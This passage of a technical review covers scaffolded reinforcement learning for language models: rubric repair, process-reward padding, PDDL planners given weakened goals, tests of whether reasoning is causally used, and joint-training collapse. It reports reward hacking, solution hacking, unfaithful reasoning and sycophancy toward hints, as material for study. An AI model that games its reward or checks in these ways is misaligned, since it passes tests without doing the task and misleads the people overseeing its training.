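3. A repair model revises the rubric.
4. RubricArmor accepts the revision if the bad response now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer finds that the valid criteria have survived.

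The cycle runs up to seven times and stops early after three rounds without an accepted revision. With Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite writing the rubrics, scoring with the repaired rubrics identified the better of two responses 77.1% of the time, averaged over nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for unrepaired rubrics and 74.0% for the best competing method. When the attacker was asked only to describe possible defects, the figure was 71.7%, so a model is evidently much better at repairing its rubric when it has an actual bad response to work from.

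Yang and colleagues then used rubrics for 2,000 requests to train three models with GRPO. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had a length-adjusted win rate of 15.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0. This rose to 18.2% with unrepaired rubrics, 22.8% with the best competitor's rubrics and 24.3% with RubricArmor's. On Qwen3-4B, RubricArmor led the best competitor by only 0.3 points. The team calls its evidence about reward hacking indirect. It consists mainly of RubricArmor's lead after adjustments for length and style, which models often inflate to get higher scores from a judge.

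The method has several gaps. The attacker has at most seven rounds per rubric, while the policy makes many attempts during training and keeps whatever works. An attack counts only if it gets *full* marks, so the search misses bad responses that fail one criterion but still outscore honest ones. If the quality judge wrongly confirms a defect, the error goes into the rubric. Even a perfect rubric doesn't help when the verifier accepts a response's own claim to have met it. These tests used rubrics for finished responses, so it is unknown how well the method would work for plans.

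### Padding a chain of steps

Developers use process reward models to score reasoning steps, hoping that good steps lead to good answers. If training adds up the scores, the model can get a higher reward by writing more steps. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained to reason about mathematics often add many correct but unnecessary steps without getting more answers right. Other models exploit their reward models by writing extremely few steps.

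Suppose a solution has four steps that score 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.9, for a total of 2.9. Adding five steps that only restate earlier results, at 0.9 each, would raise the total to 7.4 without improving the weak third step.

PURE, one of the methods in the survey, bases credit mainly on the lowest-scoring step. If the credit is the minimum score, the solution gets 0.3 with or without the padding. An extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it, so the model has to improve the third step to get more credit. PURE also mixes in a small share of rewards from checked answers. Another method in the survey rewards the difference between neighbouring scores. These differences add up to the difference between the first and last scores, however many steps lie between them.

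The minimum step score is sensitive to mistakes by the reward model. If the reward model wrongly gives a low score to 5% of sound steps, a sound ten-step solution has a 40% chance of getting at least one low score, and a three-step solution has a 14% chance. This favors writing few steps, or packing several into one, which is the other exploit in the survey.

Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Step-GRPO*, object to the minimum for a different reason. A solution may make a detour before it finds the right approach, and the minimum then judges the whole solution by the detour. Their alternative, step attention, combines all the scores into one reward for GRPO:

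$$Q_i=p_i+\frac{1}{\sqrt{i+1}},\qquad w_{ij}=\frac{e^{Q_iQ_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{Q_iQ_k/T}}$$

$$R=\frac{1}{\ln(n+e)}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\sum_j w_{ij}\,p_j$$

Here $p_i$ is the score of step $i$, with steps numbered from 0, and $n$ is the number of steps. The weights $w_{ij}$ favour steps that come early or score highly, and the temperature $T$, set to 0.3, controls how strongly. Dividing by $\ln(n+e)$, where $e$ is about 2.718, penalises a larger number of steps.

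The table applies the different rules to three invented solutions.

| Step scores | Sum | Mean | Minimum | Step attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four steps at 0.9 | 3.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.472 |
| Three steps at 0.9, then one at 0.1 | 2.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.468 |
| Eight steps at 0.9 | 7.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.379 |

Step attention discourages padding, since going from four steps to eight cuts the reward by a fifth. But a bad last step lowers the reward by less than 1%, because the formula gives that step almost no weight. This makes the formula tolerant of detours, but also of errors. The answer reward, which is weighted 4:3 against the step reward, should penalize an error that makes the answer wrong, but a faulty step followed by a right answer goes almost unpunished. Short solutions also score very well, with a single step at 0.9 earning 0.685.

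Training with step attention raised DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's accuracy on MATH500 from 84.6% to 88.0%. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, responses kept growing when the reward was the minimum, mean or maximum step score. With step attention, responses became shorter late in training and final accuracy was higher. Li and colleagues interpret this as a sign that step attention resists reward hacking. But step attention was used with a length penalty, which alone could explain the shorter responses unless the other three rules had the same penalty. Accuracy, step scores and length also can't show whether the individual steps were sound.

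### Paying for reasoning only after a right answer

A simple way to limit all these exploits is to withhold the scaffold reward when the output fails, as *R2-Write* does for open-ended writing. Posterior-GRPO applies a similar condition to code. According to a survey by Liu and colleagues, a separately trained model rates the reasoning, and the rating adds to the reward only if the program is correct.

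The policy can still game the rating in rollouts that succeed. When every program in a group passes its tests, the ratings alone decide the update, and normalisation can magnify small differences between them, as with the similarity score in *PLAN-TUNING*. A phrase that raises the rating without improving the reasoning is then rewarded as much as it would be without the condition on success. The condition also doesn't require the reasoning to have caused the success, whereas TraceLift multiplies its quality score by uplift to account for this.

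Another drawback is that when every program in a group fails, the model loses the extra guidance on problems where it most needs it.

The survey also describes PAPO, a method for mathematics whose experiments are relevant to this choice. Training with GRPO on step scores alone led to reward hacking and collapse. Multiplying the step score by the outcome reward, which also gives wrong answers no reward, produced only small and inconsistent gains over the outcome reward alone. Withholding reward from wrong answers therefore isn't enough to make step scores useful. PAPO instead adds together two advantages, one computed from outcomes and the other from step scores compared only among correct responses.

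### Solving an easier task

A scaffold can change the problem that a conventional program receives, even though flattery has no effect on the program. In *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, the scaffold is a specification that Qwen2.5-7B writes by translating a planning task from ordinary language into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). One file defines the possible actions, and another lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. The solver, a program called Fast Downward, then searches for up to 60 seconds for a plan, which is the output.

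Suppose the task is to put block A on block B and block B on block C. If the specification leaves out the second goal, the solver finds a valid plan for an easier task and reports success. Dropping a rule about which blocks can move has a similar effect. The scaffold writer can therefore earn reward by making the task easier, whereas in RLAD it could earn reward by doing the solver's work.

To measure this, the team compared the specifications with reference versions after training. A solved task counts as a *faithful success* if the specification preserves the original goal, objects and action rules. *Semantic drift* is the share of solved tasks that fail this check. The table shows averages over four kinds of task from PlanBench, a planning benchmark.

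| Method | Solved (%) | Faithful success (%) | Semantic drift (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting Qwen2.5-7B, up to six attempts | 34.8 | 27.1 | 22.1 |
| Prompting it to repair its own errors | 49.8 | 37.5 | 24.7 |
| Reinforcement learning on solver success alone | 39.8 | 25.6 | 35.7 |
| Full method without the Judge | 44.1 | 29.4 | 33.3 |
| Full method | 70.8 | 66.3 | 6.4 |

Training on solver success alone solved five percentage points more tasks than prompting with six attempts, but solved fewer faithfully. Weakened goals made up 38% of its unfaithful successes. The full method solved far more tasks with much less drift, and weakened goals affected 0.8% of all tasks, compared with about 5.5% after solver-only training.

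The full method uses one model in three roles, with no human-written PDDL examples. The Actor writes the first specification. The Judge gives it a score $s$ between 0 and 1, and the Editor makes up to five repairs, guided by the solver's error messages. PPO trains the Actor and Editor with the rewards

$$R_{\text{Actor}}=b_0+0.3\,s,\qquad R_{\text{Editor}}=b_T-0.1\,T$$

where $b_0$ is 1 if the solver succeeds with the first draft, $b_T$ is 1 if it succeeds after the last of $T$ repairs, and both are otherwise 0.

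Neither reward includes a term for faithfulness. The Judge is trained only to predict whether the solver will succeed, so a perfect Judge would give every solvable specification a score near 1, faithful or not. The actual Judge gave an average score of 0.76 to faithful solved specifications, 0.48 to unfaithful solved ones and 0.19 to unsolved ones. It reduces drift because it underestimates the solver more on unfaithful specifications, perhaps because these tend to resemble ones that fail.

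This weakens the paper's guarantee for the Judge. The guarantee bounds the Judge's average distance from true correctness by $\varepsilon+\delta$, where $\varepsilon$ is how often solver success and correctness disagree, and $\delta$ is the Judge's largest error in predicting the solver. The Judge's average score was 0.48 on specifications that the solver accepted, so $\delta$ is at least 0.52. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so such a bound guarantees very little. There is also no reason for the helpful error to last, because if the Actor found a shortcut that the solver always accepted, further training would teach the Judge to score it highly.

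The evidence for the Judge's contribution also has a problem. On Mystery BlocksWorld, a block-stacking task with disguised names, the paper reports a faithful success rate of 13% for the method without the Judge. Elsewhere, it reports a success rate of 0% for the Actor and Editor without the Judge on the same task. Unless the set-ups differed, at least one of these figures is wrong.

### When repair hides a poor first draft

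The paper argues for rewarding the Actor's first draft, even though only the final specification matters, because strong repair makes the final result uninformative about the draft. Suppose the Editor can turn any draft into a solvable specification in exactly one repair. A careful draft with a missing bracket and a careless one with the wrong goal would both receive a reward of $1-0.1=0.9$, so training on that reward alone would not favor the careful draft. The paper proves that, under such conditions, a policy can achieve the maximum reward with any proportion of correct first drafts, including none.

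Rewarding the Actor for $b_0$ encourages drafts that work without repair. The earlier experiment with TikZ drawings instead rewarded the draft for the final score. That score came from comparing the picture with the real target, so final success was stronger evidence of a good result than it is here.

The proof assumes that repairs always succeed and always take the same number of steps, so the risk it describes grows as the Editor improves. The trained Editor fell well short of this. The solver succeeded with 46.2% of first drafts, 56.5% of specifications after one repair, 63.5% after two and 70.8% after five, so the Editor rescued fewer than half of the drafts that failed. Because each repair carries a penalty of 0.1 and the process stops at the first success, even a reward for the final result would favour drafts that need fewer repairs.

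Rewarding the first draft is also only a partial remedy. It separates specifications that work from those that need repair, but it can't separate the right task from an easier one. A first draft that omits a goal can pass the solver without repair, in which case $b_0$ is 1.

### Do shared weights leave less room for hacking?

The three roles share about 95% of their weights, and the paper offers a theorem on why this should help. Let $J(\theta)$ be the Actor's expected reward and $C(\theta)$ the true rate of correct specifications. Around the current weights, the *hacking gradient* is

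$$g=\nabla J-a\nabla C,\qquad a>0$$

The vector $g$ points towards changes to the weights that raise the Actor's reward by more than an increase in correctness would explain. For a small change $\Delta$, the hacking gain is $g\cdot\Delta$. Among changes of length 1, the one in the direction of $g$ gives the largest gain, which equals the length of $g$.

The theorem then compares the number of directions in which the Actor's weights can move. A separate Actor with $P$ weights can move in any of $P$ directions. If $g$ is random, with independent components of typical size $\sigma$, the expected length of $g$ is about $\sigma\sqrt{P}$. With shared weights, the theorem covers only changes that leave the Judge and Editor unaffected. It assumes that every direction in the shared weights affects at least one of them, so only the Actor's $h$ private weights can change, and the gain is at most about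 $\sigma\sqrt{h}$. Each role's private weights are about 1.67% of the total, so sharing would reduce the possible gain by a factor of nearly eight.

The theorem follows from its assumptions, but training doesn't satisfy the most important one, that changes leave the Judge and Editor unaffected. Training adds the three objectives together, so it can favor a change that slightly harms the Judge if the Actor gains enough. The Editor's reward also depends on solver success, so a change that teaches the shared model to weaken goals can raise both the Actor's and the Editor's rewards, and the Judge can learn to predict the new successes. These are the changes to worry about, but the theorem doesn't count them because they aren't neutral.

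The coverage assumption is also very demanding. The main training run used about 12,000 solver interactions. Even if each supplied one gradient from the Judge and one from the Editor, those gradients would span at most 24,000 of roughly 7 billion directions. The paper extends the bound to $\sigma\sqrt{h+k}$ when $k$ shared directions are unconstrained. If $k$ counts the directions outside that span, it includes nearly all 7 billion, and the advantage over separate models almost disappears.

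Treating $g$ as random in every direction is a further simplification. A few effective shortcuts, such as dropping goals, might correspond to a few strong directions, and then the number of weights would be a poor measure of the danger. The result also applies to one small step, whereas hacking usually develops over many steps.

Three separate 7-billion-parameter models solved 0% of the Mystery BlocksWorld tasks. The paper presents this as consistent with the theorem. But if the models had hacked solver success, they would have solved many tasks, with high drift among them. They solved none, so they failed to learn the reward at all.

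## Testing whether the output uses the scaffold

A right answer after a sensible plan doesn't show that the plan helped, because the model might have given the same answer without it. To find out, researchers change the scaffold and see what happens to the output. Such experiments can establish three different things:

- A scaffold is *useful* if the solver succeeds more often with it than without it, which is what uplift measures.
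- A solver *follows* a scaffold if the output changes to match when the scaffold changes.
- A scaffold is a *true account* if it describes how the model actually reached the output.

None of these guarantees the others. A solver can follow a bad plan to a wrong answer. A model can also copy an answer from a note in its prompt and write a sound derivation that had nothing to do with its choice. That derivation might help another solver, but it doesn't accurately describe how the model got its answer.

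### Four tests and their confounds

| Test | What an effect suggests | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the scaffold | The scaffold is useful | The model also loses tokens, and the bare prompt may be unfamiliar |
| Replace it with one from another task | The solver follows the scaffold even against the question | The mismatch is itself strange text |
| Corrupt one step | The output depends on that step | Other steps may repeat the information, or the model may correct the error |
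| Hold the scaffold fixed and resample the output | Different scaffolds lead to different answers | On an easy question, every scaffold leads to the same answer |

TraceLift's uplift reward builds a removal test into training. RLAD's zero rewards for prompts without a scaffold were meant to make the model depend on the scaffold, which is what a removal test detects. Replacing the scaffold with filler text of the same length can show whether its content helps or only the extra tokens do, since a model does some computation at every token. A prompt without a scaffold may be unfamiliar to a model trained with scaffolds, and training a second model without them avoids this problem.

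For the resampling test, suppose plan A in the earlier counting example gives 47, 47 and 46, and plan B gives 53 all three times. The question is the same, so with enough samples a difference like this must come from the plans. If both plans gave the same mixture of answers, the choice of plan wouldn't matter.

A corruption test is more informative when the corruption should produce a particular wrong answer, as in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026). If a researcher changes the number of multiples of 5 from 20 to 21, a solver that uses the altered number should answer 48. An answer of 52 would suggest only that the change disrupted its reasoning. Even the expected wrong answer can come from copying, though. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) changed only direction words in an agent's reasoning, such as "turn left" to "turn right", and kept the description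 of the scene. If the decision flips, the text controls the decision, but the agent may just be repeating the last direction it read.

A step may still matter even when corrupting it has no effect. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that changing or deleting a single step rarely had a meaningful effect, and attributed this to repetition in the reasoning. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) tests each step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with small numerical errors in all of them, so that the earlier steps can't always make up for a corrupted one.

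Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning*, tested a model that summarises the history of a simulated company, then predicts the company's future from that summary and a list of planned actions. A false weekly loss of $5,000 in the summary lowered the prediction score by an average of 5.4 points after supervised training and 1.7 after reinforcement learning. An irrelevant fact, included as a control, changed the average by at most 0.3, so odd text alone didn't cause the drops. The smaller drop after reinforcement learning doesn't mean that the model had stopped using the summary, which was its only source for the company's history. Its score without the false fact rose from 83.2 to 87.1, so it may have learned to discount a claim that contradicted everything else.

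### Reasoning that the model follows but doesn't need

The tests can give conflicting results for the same model. In *Of Chains and Gains*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL models to reason about an image and then rate its quality. They gave one reward for a rating close to the average human rating and another for ordering pairs of images correctly. They then replaced the model's reasoning with either reasoning about a randomly chosen other image or filler.

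The table shows rank correlations with human ratings on KADID-10k, a set of artificially distorted images. A value of 1 means the two rankings are in the same order, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Model | Own reasoning | Other image's reasoning, compared with the image shown | Other image's reasoning, compared with the other image | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before training | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
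| 7B, rating reward | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| 7B, ordering reward | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.11 | 0.93 |
| 32B, before training | 0.58 | −0.04 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| 32B, rating reward | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.81 |

Before training, both models' ratings depended on the image described in the text and hardly at all on the actual image. Yet the 7B model did slightly better with filler than with its own reasoning, so the reasoning affected its ratings without improving them. The text would have looked essential in a replacement test alone and irrelevant in a removal test alone.

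After training, the 7B models based their ratings mostly on what they saw, while the 32B model still followed the reasoning text to a large extent. Reinforcement learning had nevertheless improved the trained models' reasoning, though the model that wrote it barely benefited. When the untrained 7B model read reasoning from the model trained on the rating reward, its correlation rose from 0.60 to 0.88. The trained model scored 0.88 with the untrained model's reasoning and 0.89 with its own.

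Rating an image needs little step-by-step work, so a model can often do without the text. Long calculations may be different.

### Dependence before and after training

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, ran a removal test on 40 kinds of puzzle before and after reinforcement learning. They cut the reasoning off after each token and measured how likely the model then was to give its original final answer. Their score, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), is

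$$\mathrm{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(p_k,p_T)$$

where $T$ is the number of reasoning tokens, $p_k$ is the probability of that answer after the first $k$ of them, and $\mathrm{JS}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal. If CIR is close to zero, the answer was about as likely near the start of the reasoning as at the end.

With Qwen2.5-3B and an outcome reward, CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and 18 tasks finished below 0.1. The team also trained the same model to answer directly. A second score measured whether the reasoning was enough for another model to find the answer. On tasks where both this score and CIR finished below 0.15, the reasoning model was on average 5 percentage points less accurate than the direct model. On the other tasks it was 18 points more accurate. Each model was trained with its own prompts, so this comparison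 avoids the unfamiliar-prompt problem, and its results are consistent with CIR on where reasoning matters.

A warm start, in which the model had supervised training on examples of o3-mini's reasoning before reinforcement learning, helped on eight tasks where both scores had been near zero. With 64 examples, CIR reached about 0.4, compared with 0.05 without them. Accuracy rose from about 30% to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets of examples. The examples contained reasoning but no marked final answers.

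Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, tracked Gemma-3-1B during training on arithmetic problems whose prompts included a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. They altered the guess either in the prompt or where it appeared in the reasoning, and measured how much each change shifted the answer. During ordinary reinforcement learning, the prompt gained influence relative to the reasoning as the model learned to take the guess directly from the prompt.

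Results in the same paper suggest that removing the reasoning may be a poor way to test whether it is a true account. On hard science questions where a hint had changed the answer, judge models rated Qwen3-8B as acknowledging the hint 89% of the time and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B 54%. But blocking access to the reasoning shifted Qwen3-8B's answers less than DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B's. Jia and colleagues treat this as a bias in the measure. Acknowledging a hint and relying on the reasoning could also be separate properties, since a model can take an answer straight from a hint and accurately report doing so.

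### Supplied plans, facts and sub-problems

The models discussed so far wrote their own scaffolds. *Beyond Accuracy* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2025) presents SPARKLE, a framework that tests what happens when models are given scaffolds instead. GPT-4.1 turned the reference solutions of 2,564 mathematics problems into three kinds of material: a plan without the working, the relevant facts and theorems, and a chain of sub-problems with answers. A second model and graduate students checked the results.

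Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy on five benchmarks, without supplied material, was 35.2% before training, 65.0% after GRPO on 40,000 problems, and 67.0% after a second stage on 5,700 hard problems with parts of the solutions as hints.

Plans lowered the untrained model's accuracy on every benchmark except GSM8K, the easiest of the five. After reinforcement learning, accuracy with plans was stable or slightly higher, except on AIME 2024, where the final model's accuracy fell from 50.4% to 47.9%. That is a difference of six correct answers in 240 attempts, too few to show that plans hurt accuracy on hard problems.

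Supplying facts lowered the untrained model's average by 5.4 points but raised the two trained models' averages by 4.3 and 4.2. The prompt itself may have caused part of the untrained model's drop, since Liu and colleagues found this same model very sensitive to prompt format. The trained models' results are more informative because plans and facts both lengthen the prompt, but only the facts clearly helped.

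SPARKLE concludes that reinforcement learning made the model more flexible in following plans, but stable accuracy can't show that. Accuracy would be the same whether the model ignored every plan or carried them out exactly as well as its own plans. Resampling outputs from several different plans for the same problem could distinguish these two cases.

In the sub-problem test, the model sees the original problem and the earlier sub-problems with their answers, then solves the next one. On AIME 2024, the untrained model solved 16.7% of the original problems but got every sub-problem right for only 3.3%. The final model solved 50.4% and got every sub-problem right for 17.5%. The team takes this as evidence that models struggle with detailed decomposition, but requiring every sub-problem to be right is strict. A model with 71% accuracy on each of five independent sub-problems would get all five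 right only 18% of the time. A model may also solve the original problem by a route that doesn't include these sub-problems.

### Training a model to depend on its scaffold

If outcome rewards don't make a model use its reasoning, one remedy is to reward the model for using it. Yu and colleagues added CIR to the reward for Qwen2.5-3B. CIR rose, and accuracy stayed about the same as with the outcome reward alone.

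However, a model can raise CIR in an unhelpful way. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, used the same reward to train Gemma-3-4B on two kinds of puzzle. Its reasoning averaged 316 tokens, compared with 1,890 under the outcome reward, and only 30% of it explicitly derived the answer. They suggest that vague reasoning leaves the final answer partly to chance, so cutting the text off anywhere changes that answer. Rewarding the model when inserted errors changed its answer made it correct itself less, so it passed the errors on.

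Their alternative, CRoS, keeps every line of the reasoning but shuffles the order. It scores a rollout by

$$F=\ell(s)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\ell(\tilde s_j)$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, $s$ is the original reasoning, and $\tilde s_1,\dots,\tilde s_M$ are $M$ shuffled copies (two in the experiments). A frozen copy of the original model computes these probabilities. Within each group, correct rollouts with a higher $F$ earn more, and wrong ones get no bonus.

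The table shows accuracy on 500 puzzles of five kinds that weren't in the training data. The last two columns come from a separate test with misleading hints, such as a professor's supposed answer.

| Reward | Accuracy (%) | Reasoning tokens | Sycophancy rate (%) | Reasoning that acknowledges the hint (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 41.8 | 1,890 | 13.9 | 18.8 |
| Outcome and CIR | 34.2 | 316 | 19.1 | 10.7 |
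| Outcome and CRoS | 46.8 | 1,762 | 21.8 | 34.0 |

The model trained with CRoS solved 25 more puzzles than the one trained with the outcome reward, and it also did better at four other difficulty levels. But $F$ measures how much the order matters to the *original* model, so a high $F$ doesn't prove that the trained model depends on its reasoning.

The hint results are also less reassuring than they look in the last column, because CRoS made the model more likely both to acknowledge hints and to follow them. If the sycophancy rate counts answers that a hint changed, about 14% of answers changed without acknowledgement under CRoS, compared with 11% under the outcome reward.

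Jia and colleagues kept the reward the same but changed how the weights are updated. In one version, only the positions of the reasoning tokens contribute directly to the gradient. On the arithmetic task, this kept the answer at least about as sensitive to changes in the reasoning as to changes in the prompt. On ordinary mathematics without hints, Qwen2.5-7B trained this way was as accurate as with normal reinforcement learning.

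Rewarding the output's dependence on the scaffold doesn't always increase it. *Why2Speak* (2026) used a bonus for dependence when training a model to decide whether to intervene. Measured dependence was 0.126 before training and 0.080 afterwards, which the paper treats as no real change.

### Right answers without a derivation

A scaffold can accurately describe the method a model used even when that method is poor. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai et al., 2026) uses the term *solution hacking* for a right answer that a model reaches by guessing, searching or recalling on a problem designed to test derivation. In one case, a model has to find six consecutive primes from their 32-digit product. It takes the sixth root, tests nearby numbers, and multiplies candidates until the product matches.

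This example also shows that the category is hard to apply. A number has only one prime factorisation, so a match proves the answer is correct. Whether the search counts as hacking depends on what the problem was supposed to test.

To measure how common this is, the team had experts with PhDs label 300 solutions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, then used the labels to calibrate a panel of three models. The panel votes on whether a solution is hacked and does not see the reference answer. No model judges its own solutions. The panel agreed with the experts on 75.4% of solutions.

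It flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, 28.3% of those to competition problems and 37.4% of those to problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Among answers marked correct in the two harder groups, it flagged between 8.2% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 44.1% (GPT-4.1, an older and weaker model).

These rates are not necessarily lower bounds, although Ren and colleagues call them that because the panel missed 39% of the hacks that experts had found and wrongly flagged only 17% of clean solutions. With those error rates, the panel would flag too many solutions whenever the true rate was below about 30%. The panel may wrongly flag fewer clean solutions elsewhere, as the 2.2% on easy problems suggests, because the expert set contained many suspicious solutions by design. The rise with difficulty is more trustworthy than any single rate.

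The team also told three strong models not to use shortcuts and let them decline to answer. Under the strictest instructions, accuracy on hard problems fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined 22.5% of the time. The share of answers that were both correct and unflagged fell less, from 34.7% to 31.3%. Most of the lost accuracy therefore came from the kind of solutions the panel flags, but the models also produced fewer sound solutions.

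The audit only reads solutions and doesn't alter them, so it can't show whether an answer depended on the text before it.

Ren and colleagues conjecture that outcome rewards cause solution hacking. When only the final answer counts, a lucky guess earns as much reward as a derivation, and guessing is always at least as good as giving up. They didn't test this. Comparing successive versions of commercial models can't show whether they are right, because the versions may differ in many ways besides their rewards. On a shared set of hard problems, the hacking rate fell from 49.5% to 37.0% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4. It fell from 50.3% to 20.4% between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, then rose to 35.2% with Opus 4.8. A proper test would train copies of one model with and without a penalty for shortcuts, and keep everything else the same.

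## Why joint training drifts or collapses

The tests above keep the solver fixed and change its input. In joint training, the scaffold writer and the solver both change, so each adapts to a version of the other that is soon out of date.

Suppose a writer model can list the steps of a plan forwards or backwards, and a solver model can carry them out in either order. They succeed only if they use the same order. When they don't, either model could fix the problem by switching. But if both learn from the same batch of failures and make a large update, both switch, and they fail again. With small updates, one model usually shifts slightly more than the other, and the other then adjusts to match it.

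Training one model at a time should avoid this if the updates are exact. Each model learns to raise the shared reward while the other stays fixed, so the reward might stall but could never fall. In practice, updates depend on a limited number of noisy rollouts and can overshoot, and gains on the training tasks may not carry over to other tasks.

### A program that steers the solver

*JoMoHa* reports a run in which training two models in turns went badly wrong. One model writes the scaffold, a program that runs while the other model, the solver, works on a task. The program keeps track of what has happened and directs the solver's next steps. Both models have about 9 billion parameters and were trained on ALFWorld's simulated household tasks, where completing a task earns a reward of 1 and failing earns 0.

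The run trained one model at a time, in long phases. Success rose from 83.0% at the start to 90.5% after the next stage, then fell to 78.5%, 48.5% and 31.5% over the following three. To find out why it fell, the team tested the solvers from the 78.5% and 48.5% stages, each without a program and with the program saved at the 78.5% stage.

| Solver | No program (%) | Old program (%) | Effect of the program |
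|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 82.5 | 78.5 | −4.0 |
| Later | 48.0 | 31.0 | −17.0 |

With the program held fixed, success fell by 47.5 points from the earlier solver to the later one. The solver's own decline accounts for 34.5 of those points, since its success fell by that much even without a program. The other 13.0 points come from growing incompatibility, because the same program harmed the later solver more than the earlier one.

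One task was to clean a sponge and put it on a cart. The later solver did this in 14 turns without a program, but with the old program it reached the 50-turn limit. The program looked for the solver's last action in the wrong place, so it didn't detect that the sponge was already clean and kept sending the solver back to clean it. The earlier solver had finished the same task in 14 turns with the same faulty program. Perhaps training had made the solver more likely to follow the program, even when the program was wrong, but the team didn't test this.

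The drop from 78.5% to 48.5% during the run came from the solver's decline, not from the incompatibility. By the 48.5% stage, the writer had produced a new program, and the later solver scored about the same with it as with no program.

The team suggests that the solver declined because mismatched programs filled its training with poor attempts, from which it learned worse behaviour. In a separate run, a solver trained without a program reached 89.5%, so the programs may well have been involved. But the two runs may have differed in other ways, and an ordinary optimisation failure could produce the same decline.

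### Four ways to coordinate the models

The full JoMoHa method trains both models on the same attempts. The writer produces a program, the solver attempts the task under it, and each model learns from the outcome through its own tokens. JoMoHa doesn't use GRPO. It makes one attempt per task, and each model has its own critic. The team added four measures to keep the models compatible:

- *Context* gives each critic a short note about the conditions of the attempt, including the training version, so that it can judge the result in light of the current partner. The models themselves don't see the note.
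- *ValueNorm* rescales what each critic has to predict. The writer acts once and the solver acts over many turns, so their KL penalties, and therefore their total returns, can differ in size.
- *Peer* changes how much a model learns from an attempt, depending on whether its partner would still behave that way.
- *Schedule* follows every two joint rounds with one in which only the solver learns. The writer still produces new programs in that round.

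For Peer, let $A$ be a model's advantage. The adjusted advantages are

$$\tilde A_{\text{writer}}=w_{\text{solver}}\,A_{\text{writer}},\qquad \tilde A_{\text{solver}}=w_{\text{writer}}\,A_{\text{solver}}$$

where $w$ is the probability that the partner would now produce its recorded text, divided by the probability when it produced it. JoMoHa keeps $w$ between 0.5 and 2. If the solver has become 0.6 times as likely to act as it did, the writer learns 0.6 times as much from the attempt. Small changes add up quickly in long texts, though. If each of 100 tokens becomes 1% likelier, the whole text becomes 2.7 times likelier, so many weights may sit at the limits unless the calculation allows for length.

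Context and ValueNorm would not apply to GRPO because it has no critic. GRPO can get a similar benefit by sampling several solver rollouts under the same program, as PTA-GRPO does with plans.

| Training on ALFWorld | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Writer only | 80.5 |
| Both models, no coordination measures | 88.5 |
| Solver only, without programs | 89.5 |
| Solver only, with new programs from a frozen writer | 90.5 |
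| Both models, one measure added | 91.5–92.5 |
| Both models, all four measures | 97.0 |

Training both models without the four coordination measures still reached 88.5%, compared with 31.5% for the alternating run. Adding the measures raised the result to 97.0%, but they weren't necessary to avoid the collapse. Updating both models in every round may have been enough, although no experiment changed only the length of the phases.

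Judging by the scores, ALFWorld's test had 200 tasks, so each measure alone added six to eight successes. With one score per setting, the differences among the measures are too small to rank them. The full method completed 17 more tasks than uncoordinated training, which is much harder to attribute to chance in the test. Nobody removed one measure at a time from the full method, so it isn't clear whether all four are necessary.

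The programs were also useful in themselves. The final solver scored 91.5% with no program, 92.5% with one from the untrained writer, 95.0% with one from a third of the way through training, and 96.5% with one from late in training. An old program still raised the final solver's score by 3.5 points, whereas in the alternating run an old program lowered the later solver's score by 17.0 points.

JoMoHa's lead over other methods is less certain. The strongest competitor on ALFWorld scored 84.0%, a figure the team took from another paper. The competitor's percentages for each kind of task imply that it attempted 500 tasks, so the two scores aren't from the same test. WHALE, a method the team itself ran on the 200 tasks, scored 80.5%. JoMoHa led WHALE by only 2.4 points on online shopping tasks and 2.7 on database tasks, and the studies of collapse and coordination cover only ALFWorld.

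### Staging the rewards

Another way to make the training target more stable is to teach the two skills in sequence. *PilotRL* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train one model to write a plan, carry it out, and revise it along the way.

1. For one epoch, the model learned to follow plans from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. It earned rewards for correct format, for following the plan and for completing the task efficiently.
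2. For two epochs, it learned to write plans. A rating of the plan replaced the reward for following it.
3. For the last epoch, only format and task completion counted.

The table gives average scores on six simulated environments for three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Training used tasks from four of the environments, and the other two were new to the models.

| Training schedule | Familiar environments | New environments | All six |
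|---|---|---|---|
| Follow plans, write plans, then both | 73.68 | 61.39 | 69.58 |
| Write plans, follow plans, then both | 72.79 | 59.88 | 68.48 |
| All rewards from the start | 71.64 | 58.52 | 67.27 |

Introducing the rewards in stages scored 2.3 points higher than using them all at once, and reversing the first two stages lowered the score by 1.1 points. Training with all the rewards at once didn't collapse, and it still beat ordinary GRPO without plans, which averaged 64.6.

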